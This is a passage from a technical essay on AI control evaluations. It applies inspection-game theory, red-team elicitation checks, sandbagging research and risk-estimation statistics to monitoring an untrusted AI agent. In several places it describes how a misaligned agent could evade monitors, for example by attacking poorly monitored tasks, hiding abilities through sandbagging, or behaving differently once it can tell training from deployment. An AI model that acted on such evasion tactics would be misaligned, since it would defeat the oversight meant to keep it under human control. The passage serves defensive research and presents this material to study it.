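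Suppose that the monitor in the running example sorts work into four kinds, with the following invented shares.

| Kind of work | Share of honest runs | Share of attack runs | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes access rights | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Sends data to a new address | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Edits the automated tests | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 88% | 15% | 0.17 |

With a false alarm rate of 2%, the best test flags the first two kinds and detects 70% of attacks. Flagging a fifth of the edits to the automated tests instead would produce the same false alarm rate but detect only 3% of attacks.

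The lemma takes the attack column as given, but in a control evaluation the red team chooses that column. Once it learned the rule, it would stop changing access rights and put its attacks among the edits and the ordinary work. So the blue team has to find the test that performs best when each test is judged against the attack most damaging to it. The game over v(α) describes this problem. When the game has a solution, the blue team's test is a Neyman-Pearson test against the red team's best attack, and no other attack does better against that test.

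Avenhaus and Zamir give such a solution for material accountancy with normally distributed measurement errors. The inspector adds up the discrepancies from all periods and ignores the intermediate stocktakes. The operator spreads the theft across the periods, taking more when the measurements are less certain. If there are two periods with independent errors, and the standard deviation is twice as large in one, the operator takes four-fifths of the stolen material in that period. A red team might likewise favour tasks on which honest work varies a lot.

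In the nuclear game, the operator must steal a fixed total, the amount that would be dangerous. Without that condition, the best way to avoid detection would be to steal almost nothing. Control evaluations have the same problem if they score the red team on detection alone, because the team could lower the detection rate with attacks too weak to do harm. Scoring the probability that an attack goes uncaught and succeeds by the referee's standard avoids this problem and keeps the game zero-sum.

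The cap on false alarms also determines usefulness. In the running example, usefulness at a false alarm rate α is 80% minus 30α percentage points, because the weaker model's success rate is 30 points lower on the work it redoes. Each cap defines a zero-sum game, whose value is the best safety the blue team can guarantee with the monitoring available to it at that level of usefulness. Plotting the safety-usefulness frontier therefore means solving the game, or approximating it, at a series of caps.

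The argument depends on honest work looking the same in deployment as in the honest runs. An agent that altered its ordinary work to set off the monitor could raise the false alarm rate, and the two halves of the problem would no longer be fully independent.

### Why the blue team commits first

A company installs its monitoring before the agent starts work, and the same design covers 100,000 tasks a year. The agent can respond to the monitoring on each task, but the company can't redesign it for each attack. So it is natural to model the blue team as committing to a strategy first, including any randomisation, and the red team as responding. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and the airport patrol program described earlier uses the same order.

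By the minimax theorem, a blue team that can randomise is no worse off going first in a zero-sum game. Going first can even help when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Von Stengel, building on Maschler, examined an inspector who announces the inspection probabilities and can prove that a random device makes each decision. The inspector uses the same probabilities as in the game without an announcement. These probabilities leave the violator indifferent between acting and staying honest, but with the announcement the violator stays honest until the inspections run out. If the violator did anything else, the inspector could raise the probabilities slightly and make honesty strictly better. An inspector who hadn't committed would be tempted to stop inspecting once the violator behaved honestly.

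This relies on an indifferent opponent choosing what the leader prefers. The same assumption is standard in security research, and an example in *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018) shows how much it can affect the defender's expected loss. Two guards cover four targets at random, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66, and the attacker's expected gain is zero for every target. The defender's expected loss is 0.5 if the attacker hits the first target and about 4.7 if it is the fourth. The survey defends the assumption by arguing that small changes to the coverage would usually steer the attacker to the target the defender prefers.

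That defence requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs precisely, and nobody knows what a treacherous model would gain or lose. The problem doesn't arise in a zero-sum game, because any two attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

### Attackers who can be deterred

Much of the research on enforcement is about how to make violations unprofitable. Many of these models descend from Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, which treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of punishment. Ticket inspection is a simple case. According to Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), the share of passengers an inspector checks should equal the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking 5% makes a passenger indifferent between paying and not paying. Avenhaus noted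 that the figures for Munich roughly satisfied this condition, although the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost.

By the same reasoning, an agent in the running example that weighed its 0.12 chance of succeeding uncaught against its 0.70 chance of being caught would attack only if success were worth more than 0.70/0.12, or about 5.8, times what it would lose when caught. If success were worth less than that, the agent would not attack and the company's real risk would be zero, even though the control evaluation would still give a safety of 0.88.

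Two papers from 2026 apply such models to audits and reach results that look contradictory. In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues' *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), one model, the solver, answers questions and gets some benefit from giving a persuasive wrong answer. A second model, the auditor, decides whether to check. The auditor earns a reward C for catching a bad answer, pays K for each audit and loses F for a false positive. Let G be the solver's benefit from a bad answer and P the difference between its reward for passing an audit and its reward for failing one. If G is smaller than P, and C is larger than K, the equilibrium is

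share of good answers = (C − K) / (C + F), and audit rate = G / P.

When C = 10, K = 1, F = 2, G = 1 and P = 5, the solver gives good answers 75% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling P to 10 halves the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of good answers at 75%. If the audit rate stayed the same, the harsher penalty would discourage bad answers and each check would be less likely to find one, so the auditor responds by checking less. Agarwal and colleagues also found that models in training don't settle at this equilibrium, so the researchers varied the rewards as training proceeded. In experiments on programming tasks, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52%.

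*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models auditing as a game in which raising penalties can only help the auditor. The auditor is an agency that pays benefits to people who may lie about their circumstances, and it commits in advance to an audit probability for each kind of claim. A false claim is worth the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. People tell the truth if their honest claim pays more than the best lie, and otherwise choose the most profitable lie. When several options are equally good, Das and colleagues assume that people coordinate on the outcome that is worst for the agency. Under this assumption, an exactly optimal policy may not exist, because the agency has to audit slightly more than the level at which people are indifferent, and however small the extra amount is, a smaller one would also work.

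The two results differ because the agency commits to an audit rate and keeps to it when people become more honest, whereas the auditor in the solver-auditor game then audits less. A company could abandon such a commitment without deciding to, if its managers cut the audit budget after a year in which reviewers found nothing.

Control evaluations leave deterrence out and assume that the agent always attacks. This has the advantage of requiring fewer guesses. In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the economist Akira Okada explains that if inspectors presume a violation in a zero-sum game, the best strategies depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. To study deterrence, inspectors also have to put numbers on what each side wants. International inspectors can at least argue about what a government would lose from sanctions.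 For an AI model, it isn't clear that being withdrawn counts as a loss, and a developer who guessed wrong could rely on deterrence that didn't exist.

Avenhaus argues that nobody can show that honesty is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get from cheating. He reports that officials and political scientists have long criticised analysts for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified, which can sound like an accusation.

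### Long tasks

The games so far have a few moves each. An agent working for hours might run hundreds of commands, learn from the results and spread its attack over many commands, while the monitor repeatedly decides whether to intervene. A partially observable stochastic game can describe this. The game moves through a series of states, which might include the contents of the company's files and how much of the attack is complete. At each step, each player gets a partial view of the state and chooses an action. The monitor can see the agent's commands without knowing the plan behind them, and the agent, which can see the files, may not know its own suspicion score. The current state and the players' actions together determine the probabilities for the next state. A strategy has to specify what a player does after every possible history of its own observations and actions.

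If the task has a maximum length and finitely many options at each step, the minimax theorem still applies and the game has a value. Finding it by listing the strategies is impractical, because ten options at each of 50 steps give 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of actions, before counting the monitor's responses. Von Stengel could avoid this problem because only the number of periods, inspections and violations left mattered in his game, and not the order of past moves. His method also needed special payoffs when the inspector didn't know about past violations. Maschler asked him in 1991 whether solutions for fully informed players could help with games outside that special case, and von Stengel left the question to future work in his 2016 paper.

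Testers therefore approximate by holding the monitoring fixed while the red team looks for its best response, then holding the attacks fixed while the blue team looks for its own, and repeating. In the audit game, this simple version cycles forever without reaching the 40/60 mix. The company audits A, so the attacker moves to B. The company then audits B, so the attacker moves back to A.

One remedy, the double oracle method, is for each side to keep all its past strategies. After each round, the testers solve the small game made up of the strategies found so far, and each side then looks for a best response to the other's mixture. The process stops when neither side can find an improvement. In the audit game, it stops once both lists contain A and B, with the correct value of 0.36. *Stackelberg Security Games* cites a 2011 version by Manish Jain and colleagues for security games on networks.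 In a long agent task, though, the process stops when the people and models doing the search run out of ideas, and a better attack may still exist.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

Let x be the monitoring that the company will actually use, and let S(x, y) be its safety against an attack strategy y. The worst-case safety is the lowest value over all the attack strategies that the rules allow:

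W(x) = min over allowed y of S(x, y).

A red team plays one particular strategy, r, from the allowed set. Since the minimum of a set can't be larger than any of its members,

W(x) ≤ S(x, r).

The measured safety is therefore an upper bound on worst-case safety. If the red team in the running example gets 12% of its attacks through, worst-case safety is at most 0.88, but that figure doesn't show how much lower it might be. The two are equal only if the red team has found a best response to the monitoring. In their model, Avenhaus and Zamir judge every test against such a response, the plan most favourable to the operator, which they can work out with algebra. When the monitor reads code, the red team has to search for that plan.

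The bound gets tighter as more teams try. If three independent teams working under the same rules find safety levels of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85, worst-case safety is at most 0.85. The average of 0.88 would be the wrong figure to report, because the company can't count on facing an average team. One team's results can also give a tighter bound when split by task. In the earlier example, the monitor is weaker on half of the tasks. If the rules let the agent choose its task, the team's runs on that half show that worst-case safety is at most 0.80. These bounds hold for the true success rates, which a few hundred runs can only estimate. A tester who searches many small groups of runs for the lowest figure will find some that are low by chance.

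A better blue-team monitor may raise W(x), but the test still measures S(x, r), and the gap between them depends on the attackers. The gap may even widen if the new monitor stops the attacks the red team knows but not others.

A lower bound on safety requires an argument that covers every allowed attack, including those nobody has thought of. Random review makes such an argument possible. If people review a random 5% of all work before it goes into use, and never miss an attack in the work they review, every attack has at least a 5% chance of detection. This guarantees a safety of only 0.05 against a single attack.

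The stronger guarantee that the audit game seemed to offer depends on the assumed recognition rates of 0.9 for type A attacks and 0.6 for type B. With those rates, auditing A with probability 0.4 gives a detection probability of 0.36 whichever type the attacker chooses. A real company would have to estimate the rates from attacks written by a red team. If a more skilful attacker could disguise type B attacks so well that reviewers recognised only 30% of them, the company would still audit B 60% of the time but would catch only 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of those attacks, half of what it thought it had guaranteed.

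## Checking that the red team is strong enough

If few attacks get past a monitor, the monitoring may be good or the red team may be bad at attacking, and the score alone doesn't show which. In the running example, 12% of attacks succeed uncaught, so worst-case safety is at most 0.88. A weaker red team facing the same monitor would have produced a higher safety estimate.

Research on adversarial examples shows that a defence can pass its inventors' tests and still fail against a stronger attack. In 2017 almost nobody who proposed a defence tested it against attacks designed for that defence, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recently published defences, almost all of which had survived such tests by their inventors, and got past every one with existing tools. The inventors had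 often reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

A red team in a control evaluation can be weak because its people miss the best plan or because the model carries out a good plan badly. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the full ability of a model or team in a test, and evaluators can check in several ways whether they have done enough of it.

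### Effort and results

The simplest check is to plot the success rate of the best attack found so far against the effort spent, which can be measured in hours of work, strategies tried, or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). If the curve is still rising when the test stops, more effort would probably have found a better attack.

Suppose the red team's best attack succeeded uncaught 6% of the time after 10 hours of work, 8% after 20, 10% after 40 and 12% after 80. Each doubling of effort added two percentage points, so the results would form a straight line on a logarithmic scale for effort, where each doubling has the same width. Plotted against hours on an ordinary scale, they would seem to level off, because the last two percentage points took 40 hours and the previous two took 20. But if the pattern continued, four more doublings, to 1,280 hours, would bring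 the rate to 20%.

AI agents behave similarly on hacking tasks. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the testers doubled the number of tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had usually levelled off early, so an evaluator who based the token budget on them would now stop too soon. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In a control evaluation, this would tend to remove the attacks that take the longest.

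Some curves do flatten. Every model that UK AISI tested on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, levelled off within its usual budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports a plateau in every release period it examined. UK AISI found that extra effort helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A red-team model that isn't given its suspicion score gets little such feedback, so its curve may flatten early even when better attacks exist.

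A flat curve can also be badly misleading. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model to hide its coding ability whenever a certain cue appeared. It passed about 65% of test cases without the cue and about 20% with it. They then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, but the score stayed flat. An evaluator who didn't know about the hidden ability would have concluded that the model had reached its limit. Training it on good worked examples instead restored its full performance after about 100 steps. So a plateau shows that one way of searching has stopped producing results. Before relying on it, the red team should bring in new people or try another training method.

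Software testers have a more exact way to judge whether a search has levelled off. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats testing a program like an ecologist's search for species, and estimates the probability that the next test will reveal something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the Good-Turing estimate, which in its basic form is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a red team has 50 successful attacks, and four of them each exploit a weakness that no other attack used, the chance that the next success will exploit a new weakness is about 4/50, or 8%. In one automated testing campaign that Böhme describes, the estimate after 100 hours was about 2 in 100 million, so testers could expect to run 50 million more inputs before finding a new path through the program. The estimate assumes that the search continues in the same way,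 which is true of an automated search but may not be true of human red-teamers, who can think of new kinds of attack.

### Planted weaknesses

Nobody knows how many weaknesses a monitor has, so evaluators can't directly work out what share the red team has found, but they can do this for weaknesses they plant themselves. The referee plants weaknesses in a copy of the monitoring system, such as a type of file that the monitor skips, and counts how many the red team finds without being told about them. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same practice in software security, where companies insert known flaws to measure how many their testers find.

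Suppose the red team finds 16 of 20 planted weaknesses, or 80%, along with 12 real ones. If real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, the monitor has about 12/0.8 = 15 real weaknesses, of which about three remain undiscovered. Because 20 is a small sample, the team's true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which puts the total between about 13 and 21.

The larger problem is that the referee can only plant weaknesses that somebody has already thought of, and other people are likely to think of those too. So the 80% is probably too high for real weaknesses, and the estimate of 15 is probably too low. One remedy is to restore real weaknesses that the blue team fixed in earlier versions of the monitor, especially those that took a long time to find. Even then, a bad result is more informative than a good one. A team that finds only five of 20 simple planted weaknesses isn't ready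 to test the monitor, but a team that finds all 20 may still miss a subtle one. The safety score also has to exclude attacks that use a planted weakness, since the deployed monitor won't have that weakness.

### Two independent teams

A company can also hire a second red team and compare what the two teams find, without planting anything. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags.

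Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 12, or half. If it finds half of all weaknesses, its 10 are half of the total, so the estimate is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 weaknesses, which leaves an estimated four that neither has found. This suggests that the earlier estimate of 15 was too low, either by chance or because the planted weaknesses were easier to find than the real ones. The new estimate of 20 depends heavily on how many weaknesses both teams found. With four shared weaknesses instead of six it would be 30, and with eight it would be 15. The referee must decide beforehand what counts as one weakness, because two teams may describe the same flaw differently.

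*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that capture-recapture assumes each item is equally likely to be found. Monitors break this assumption because some of their weaknesses are easier to find than others. If the monitor had 10 more weaknesses that neither team could find, the two lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 20 when the true number was 30.

The estimate is also too low if the hard weaknesses are merely unlikely to be found. Suppose a monitor has 10 easy weaknesses, each of which a team finds with probability 0.9, and 30 hard ones, each with probability 0.1. On average, each team would find 12 weaknesses, nine easy and three hard, and the two teams would share about 8.4, nearly all of them easy. This overlap makes the teams look more thorough than they are, so the estimate would be 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, when the true number is 40.

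Two teams with the same training, or using the same AI model to generate ideas, tend to miss the same weaknesses, which lowers the estimate further. If they divide the work, so that one studies file access and the other network traffic, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. Evaluators should therefore choose teams with different backgrounds, let both search everywhere, and treat the result as a rough minimum.

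A count of weaknesses doesn't give the probability that an attack succeeds. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that count software defects, because the risk to users depends on how often they run into each defect. An agent attacking on purpose would look for the most useful weakness, so a single undiscovered one could matter more than the 16 the company knows about.

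The second team's attacks also help with the safety estimate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) advises testers of image classifiers to take the most damaging attack for each image and average those results, instead of averaging each attack over all images and reporting the worst average. If one team's attack succeeds uncaught on 12% of tasks and the other's on 8%, with no overlap, an agent that knew which attack suited each task would succeed uncaught on 20%.

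### Refusals and clumsy attacks

Some attack runs fail because the model never tried to attack. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model may refuse openly or do the assigned work but leave out the harm. If the referee counts these runs as failed attacks, the monitoring will appear more effective than it is.

Suppose the testers carry out 100 attack runs, with results that match the running example. The monitor catches 70, 12 succeed uncaught, and 18 fail uncaught. The referee reads the transcripts and finds that the model did only honest work in 10 of those 18. The result depends on how the referee treats those 10 runs.

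| Treatment of the 10 refusals | Share of attacks that succeed uncaught | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failed attacks | 12/100 | 0.88 |
| Leave them out | 12/90 | 0.87 |
| Count them as successes | 22/100 | 0.78 |

Leaving out the runs where the model refuses is reasonable if it refuses at random. But if it refuses mainly when the harm would be worst or easiest, the remaining runs aren't typical, and the true figure could be closer to 0.78. Reducing the refusals and rerunning the tasks is better.

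A model might also fail through clumsiness, for example by writing a command in the wrong format, misreading its instructions or running out of tokens halfway through. If a small fix would remove the problem on every kind of task, the evaluators should make it and repeat the run, because a real agent might not have the problem. If the model misunderstands the code it is trying to sabotage, and several attempts to help it have failed, the failure is more likely to be a real limit. The referee can also ask the model to make the same harmful change openly, as an assigned task inside an isolated test system. A model that does this reliably has the technical skill but has trouble hiding the change.

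Sorting failures this way requires reading many transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to read failed runs for subtle refusals and formatting errors. Its guidance allows AI models to do some of the reading if people check a representative sample of their judgements.

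Transcripts won't reveal a model that underperforms skilfully. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team secretly trained some of five models to do worse on tests than they could, a behaviour called sandbagging, and another team tried to identify which ones. The investigators found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of one sandbagging model, which had learned to imitate a weaker model. They did suspect an honest model that was weak and kept repeating commands that had already failed. Training the sandbagging models not to refuse didn't improve their performance, so a red team that has eliminated every refusal can't assume that its model is trying its best.

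### Separate tasks for practice and scoring

The teams need tasks to practise on, but their results on those tasks don't reliably predict their results on new ones. If a red team tries 20 strategies on 50 runs each, and every strategy has a true success rate of 12%, the best one will probably appear to succeed about 20% of the time by luck. On new tasks, its success rate would fall back to 12%.

A blue team that adjusts its monitor and scores it on the same runs will overstate safety instead, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

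The International Network's guidance recommends splitting the tasks three ways. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The guidance calls tuning and scoring on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of tasks matters more.

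In a control evaluation, neither team should see the scoring tasks beforehand. The blue team finalises its monitor first, the red team then uses the practice tasks to adapt its attacks to that monitor, and the referee runs both on the scoring tasks. *Obfuscated Gradients* compares the final attack on a completed defence to evaluating a model on test data. If the blue team changes the monitor after seeing the final result, the red team needs time to adapt again, and the referee needs new tasks.

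Keeping tasks back for scoring makes the estimate less precise. With 200 tasks, a referee might use four for exploring, 146 for tuning and 50 for scoring. If six of 50 attacks succeed uncaught, the measured rate is 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%. More runs on the same 50 tasks would reduce some of this uncertainty but wouldn't show how the attack does on other kinds of work. A large drop in the success rate between practice and scoring suggests that the red team fitted its attacks too closely to the practice tasks.

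### Recovering abilities hidden on purpose

Evaluators can test their elicitation methods by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether the methods recover it, which applies the planted-weakness idea to the attacker. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Since each model's performance with the password showed what it could do, they could measure how much of the ability each method recovered.

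The tasks included 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. For each task, the researchers used 30% of the problems for elicitation and a separate 20% to measure the result. When the model had to write a long answer, training it on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. For multiple-choice questions, this took a few hundred examples.

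Poor demonstrations left much of the ability hidden, no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, but it was less reliable because the model had to produce some good answers before training could reward them. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. Most of the experiments used locks added later, so their results may overstate how easily training can reveal abilities that a model hides for other reasons.

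More recent studies have made the test harder. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the investigators correctly classified only one of the five models when they weren't allowed to train them, and two when they were. But training on one correct demonstration of the test task recovered all the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, although the researchers didn't confirm this for one of the two until after the game. The study was small, with one team of investigators and ten models across a trial game and the final game.

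Good demonstrations may not exist when the model is better at a task than anyone who could provide them. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studied this by using only weaker models to supervise training. Worked examples from the weaker model got the sandbagging model to try properly, and reinforcement learning then improved it further. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, the combination recovered 88–99% of full performance even with a very weak supervisor. Neither step was reliable alone. The approach failed when the model could tell training from deployment, because it could perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

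An earlier study found that researchers could recover a model's hidden abilities by retraining it but not by adjusting its internal activity. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found a different adjustment that recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on eleven models locked to hide their abilities, without retraining them, but it failed on a harder kind of lock. A red team that relies on one elicitation method should therefore test it on a locked copy of its own attack model, preferably with more than one kind of lock. Success would show that the method can undo those locks, but not that it can recover an ability the model hid in some other way.

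### Giving the attacker too much ability

Training can also make the attacker better than the agent it represents. The red team then succeeds with skills the deployed model lacks, so the safety estimate is too low. One of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models gained about 35 percentage points on a hacking test after training on a single demonstration, although the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised its score by only 13. Two models that were not sandbagging gained 10 points on other tests. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

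Scores before training can't separate a hidden ability from a missing one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much a model has to learn during training. Before each training example, they record the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability and which they can express in bits. They subtract the average loss of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

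excess description length = sum over training examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples).

Two models might each train on 1,000 examples, with their loss falling from 3 bits to 1 bit. The first stays at 3 bits for five examples and then drops to 1, so its total is 5 × 2 = 10 bits. The second improves evenly over all 1,000 examples, averaging 1 bit above its final loss, so its total is about 1,000 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, while the second probably learned it. *Bits That Count* tested the measure on real models and found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

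Limiting how many of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) training can change may give a similar signal. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10–100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full training, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If an attacker improves only after extensive changes to its parameters, it is more likely to be learning something new than using an ability it already had. These methods come from tasks with known answers, and they are unlikely to separate the two cases sharply for a long, disguised attack.

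A company can estimate a range for safety against the real agent by testing two attackers. The first is the deployed model with no attack training, given a good prompt, the tools it has in deployment and a large token budget. The second is the same model after training on demonstrations of successful attacks from the practice tasks. If the first attacker succeeds uncaught 12% of the time and the second 20%, safety against the real agent probably lies between 0.80 and 0.88. It could still be below 0.80 if the demonstrations were poor or the trained attacker missed a better plan.

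The amount of training helps show where in that range the true figure lies. If the success rate jumped to 20% after one or two demonstrations, the deployed model probably has most of the ability already, and 0.80 is the better estimate. If the rate rose slowly over thousands of examples, the true figure is probably nearer 0.88. Evaluators can also give the same training to a model that they know isn't hiding anything and measure how much it improves. Taylor and colleagues' investigators did this, but the gains varied a lot between honest models. A company that still can't tell should plan for 0.80, particularly if it intends to keep training its agent on similar work.

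## Estimating the risk of a long deployment from a short test

The company in the running example wants to know what could go wrong over a year of 100,000 tasks, but its testers may have time for only a few hundred attack runs. At one attack per 100,000 tasks, the company would have to run 10 million tasks, or a century of work, to see about 100 attacks, and only about 12 of those would succeed uncaught.

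Developers of driverless cars have the same problem. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that people drive. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to travel to measure a rate that low. The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the testers observe. With x failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the rate itself, so a margin of 20% takes

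(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 failures.

At the fatality rate of human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to about 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 400 years to cover that distance. Safer cars would take even longer to reach 96 deaths.

The company would need about 96 successful, uncaught attacks for the same precision. At one attack per 100,000 tasks, with 12% of attacks succeeding uncaught, that would take 80 million tasks, or 800 years. If testers order an attack in every run, they need only about 800 runs.

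### Upsampling

Upsampling makes attacks far more common in the test than in deployment and then corrects for the difference. The correction is easy if the testers keep the two kinds of run separate. They measure the false alarm rate and usefulness on honest runs, and the three possible outcomes of an attack on attack runs. They then assume that the agent attacks on a share π of its tasks in deployment, and combine the results at that rate:

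share of work flagged = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × detection rate,

risk per task = π × P(an attack succeeds uncaught).

Suppose the testers carry out 500 honest runs and 500 attack runs, with results that match the running example. The monitor flags 10 honest runs and 350 attack runs, and 60 attacks succeed uncaught. If the testers pooled all 1,000 runs, they would estimate that the monitor flags 36% of the agent's work and that 6% of tasks end in unnoticed harm. With π at 1 in 100,000, the correct figures are about 2.0% and 1.2 in a million.

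A control evaluation doesn't give a value for π, but the company can repeat the calculation for several values without new runs. It can also leave π out and report the risk per attack, as in the safety figure of 0.88.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, object to upsampling because causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous, even in a test. A control evaluation reduces this danger by staging the attacks in a simulated workplace, provided the simulation is properly sealed off.

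### Importance weighting

Testers may also want to spread the attack runs unevenly, for example by using more on tasks where they suspect the monitor is weak. A plain average of the results would then give those tasks too much influence, which importance weighting corrects.

Let p(x) be the probability that an attack in deployment falls on task x, q(x) the probability that an attack run in the test does, and f(x) the probability that an attack on that task succeeds uncaught. The company wants the sum of p(x)f(x) over all tasks. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

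Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is the average of each result multiplied by its weight, p(x)/q(x), over tasks drawn as in the test. To estimate it, the testers score each attack 1 if it succeeds uncaught and 0 otherwise, multiply each score by its weight, and divide the total by the number of runs.

Suppose the monitor flags 75% of attacks on nine-tenths of the tasks and 25% on the rest. Its average detection rate is still 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. If 40% of missed attacks work on either kind of task, an attack succeeds uncaught with probability 0.10 on the well-monitored tasks and 0.30 on the others. Testers who divided their attack runs equally between the two kinds would see a raw success rate of 20%. For an agent that attacks at random, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the corrected figure is

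0.5 × 1.8 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.12.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test, if three conditions hold. Every task on which a deployed agent might attack and succeed must have some chance of being included in the test. The testers must know the weights. An attack on a given task must be as likely to succeed in the test as in deployment. If the testers left out the poorly monitored tenth, they would estimate 0.09 instead of 0.12, and extra runs on the other tasks wouldn't correct the error.

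An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. If the testers put only five of 500 runs on the well-monitored tasks, each of those five would have a weight of 90. The true contribution of these tasks is 0.09, but a single success among the five runs would add 90/500 = 0.18 to the estimate, and if none succeeded, the tasks would add nothing.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used importance weighting to test driverless cars. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at well-chosen moments. They weighted each crash by the probability of the manoeuvres leading to it in ordinary traffic, simulated from real driving data, divided by their probability in this hostile traffic. The car crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 hostile trips, compared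 with 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary ones. After weighting, the two sets of crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 trips on average in hostile traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic.

The method can also go wrong. In another version of Feng and colleagues' training, the crash rate rose as training went on, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated how often the car would crash. They could see this because they had checked the test against direct simulation of ordinary traffic. A company testing for attacks that happen once in 100,000 tasks would rarely have such a check.

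Language models suit the method in one respect, because anyone with access to a model's internals can calculate the probability that it writes a given text. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of several models to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from the altered models and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the procedure that produced it. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500.

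This approach estimates how often an unaltered model gives harmful answers, so it might eventually help a company choose π. So far, Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single answers from fairly small models. In a long task, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps, which can vary enormously when there are hundreds of them. The method also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, and the researchers acknowledge that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge misses.

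### Attackers who choose the task

Data from real traffic supply p(x) for driverless cars, but in a control evaluation p(x) depends on the attacker. As in the earlier example of timing, the figure of 0.12 holds only for an agent that attacks tasks at random. An agent that can recognise the poorly monitored tenth of tasks will attack only those, where an attack is detected with probability 0.25 and succeeds uncaught with probability 0.30. Safety against a single attack then falls from 0.88 to 0.70.

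A tenth of the year's work is 10,000 tasks, so the agent has plenty of opportunities. It doesn't have to recognise them perfectly. If only half of the tasks it picks are poorly monitored, the detection rate is 0.50 and an attack succeeds uncaught with probability 0.20.

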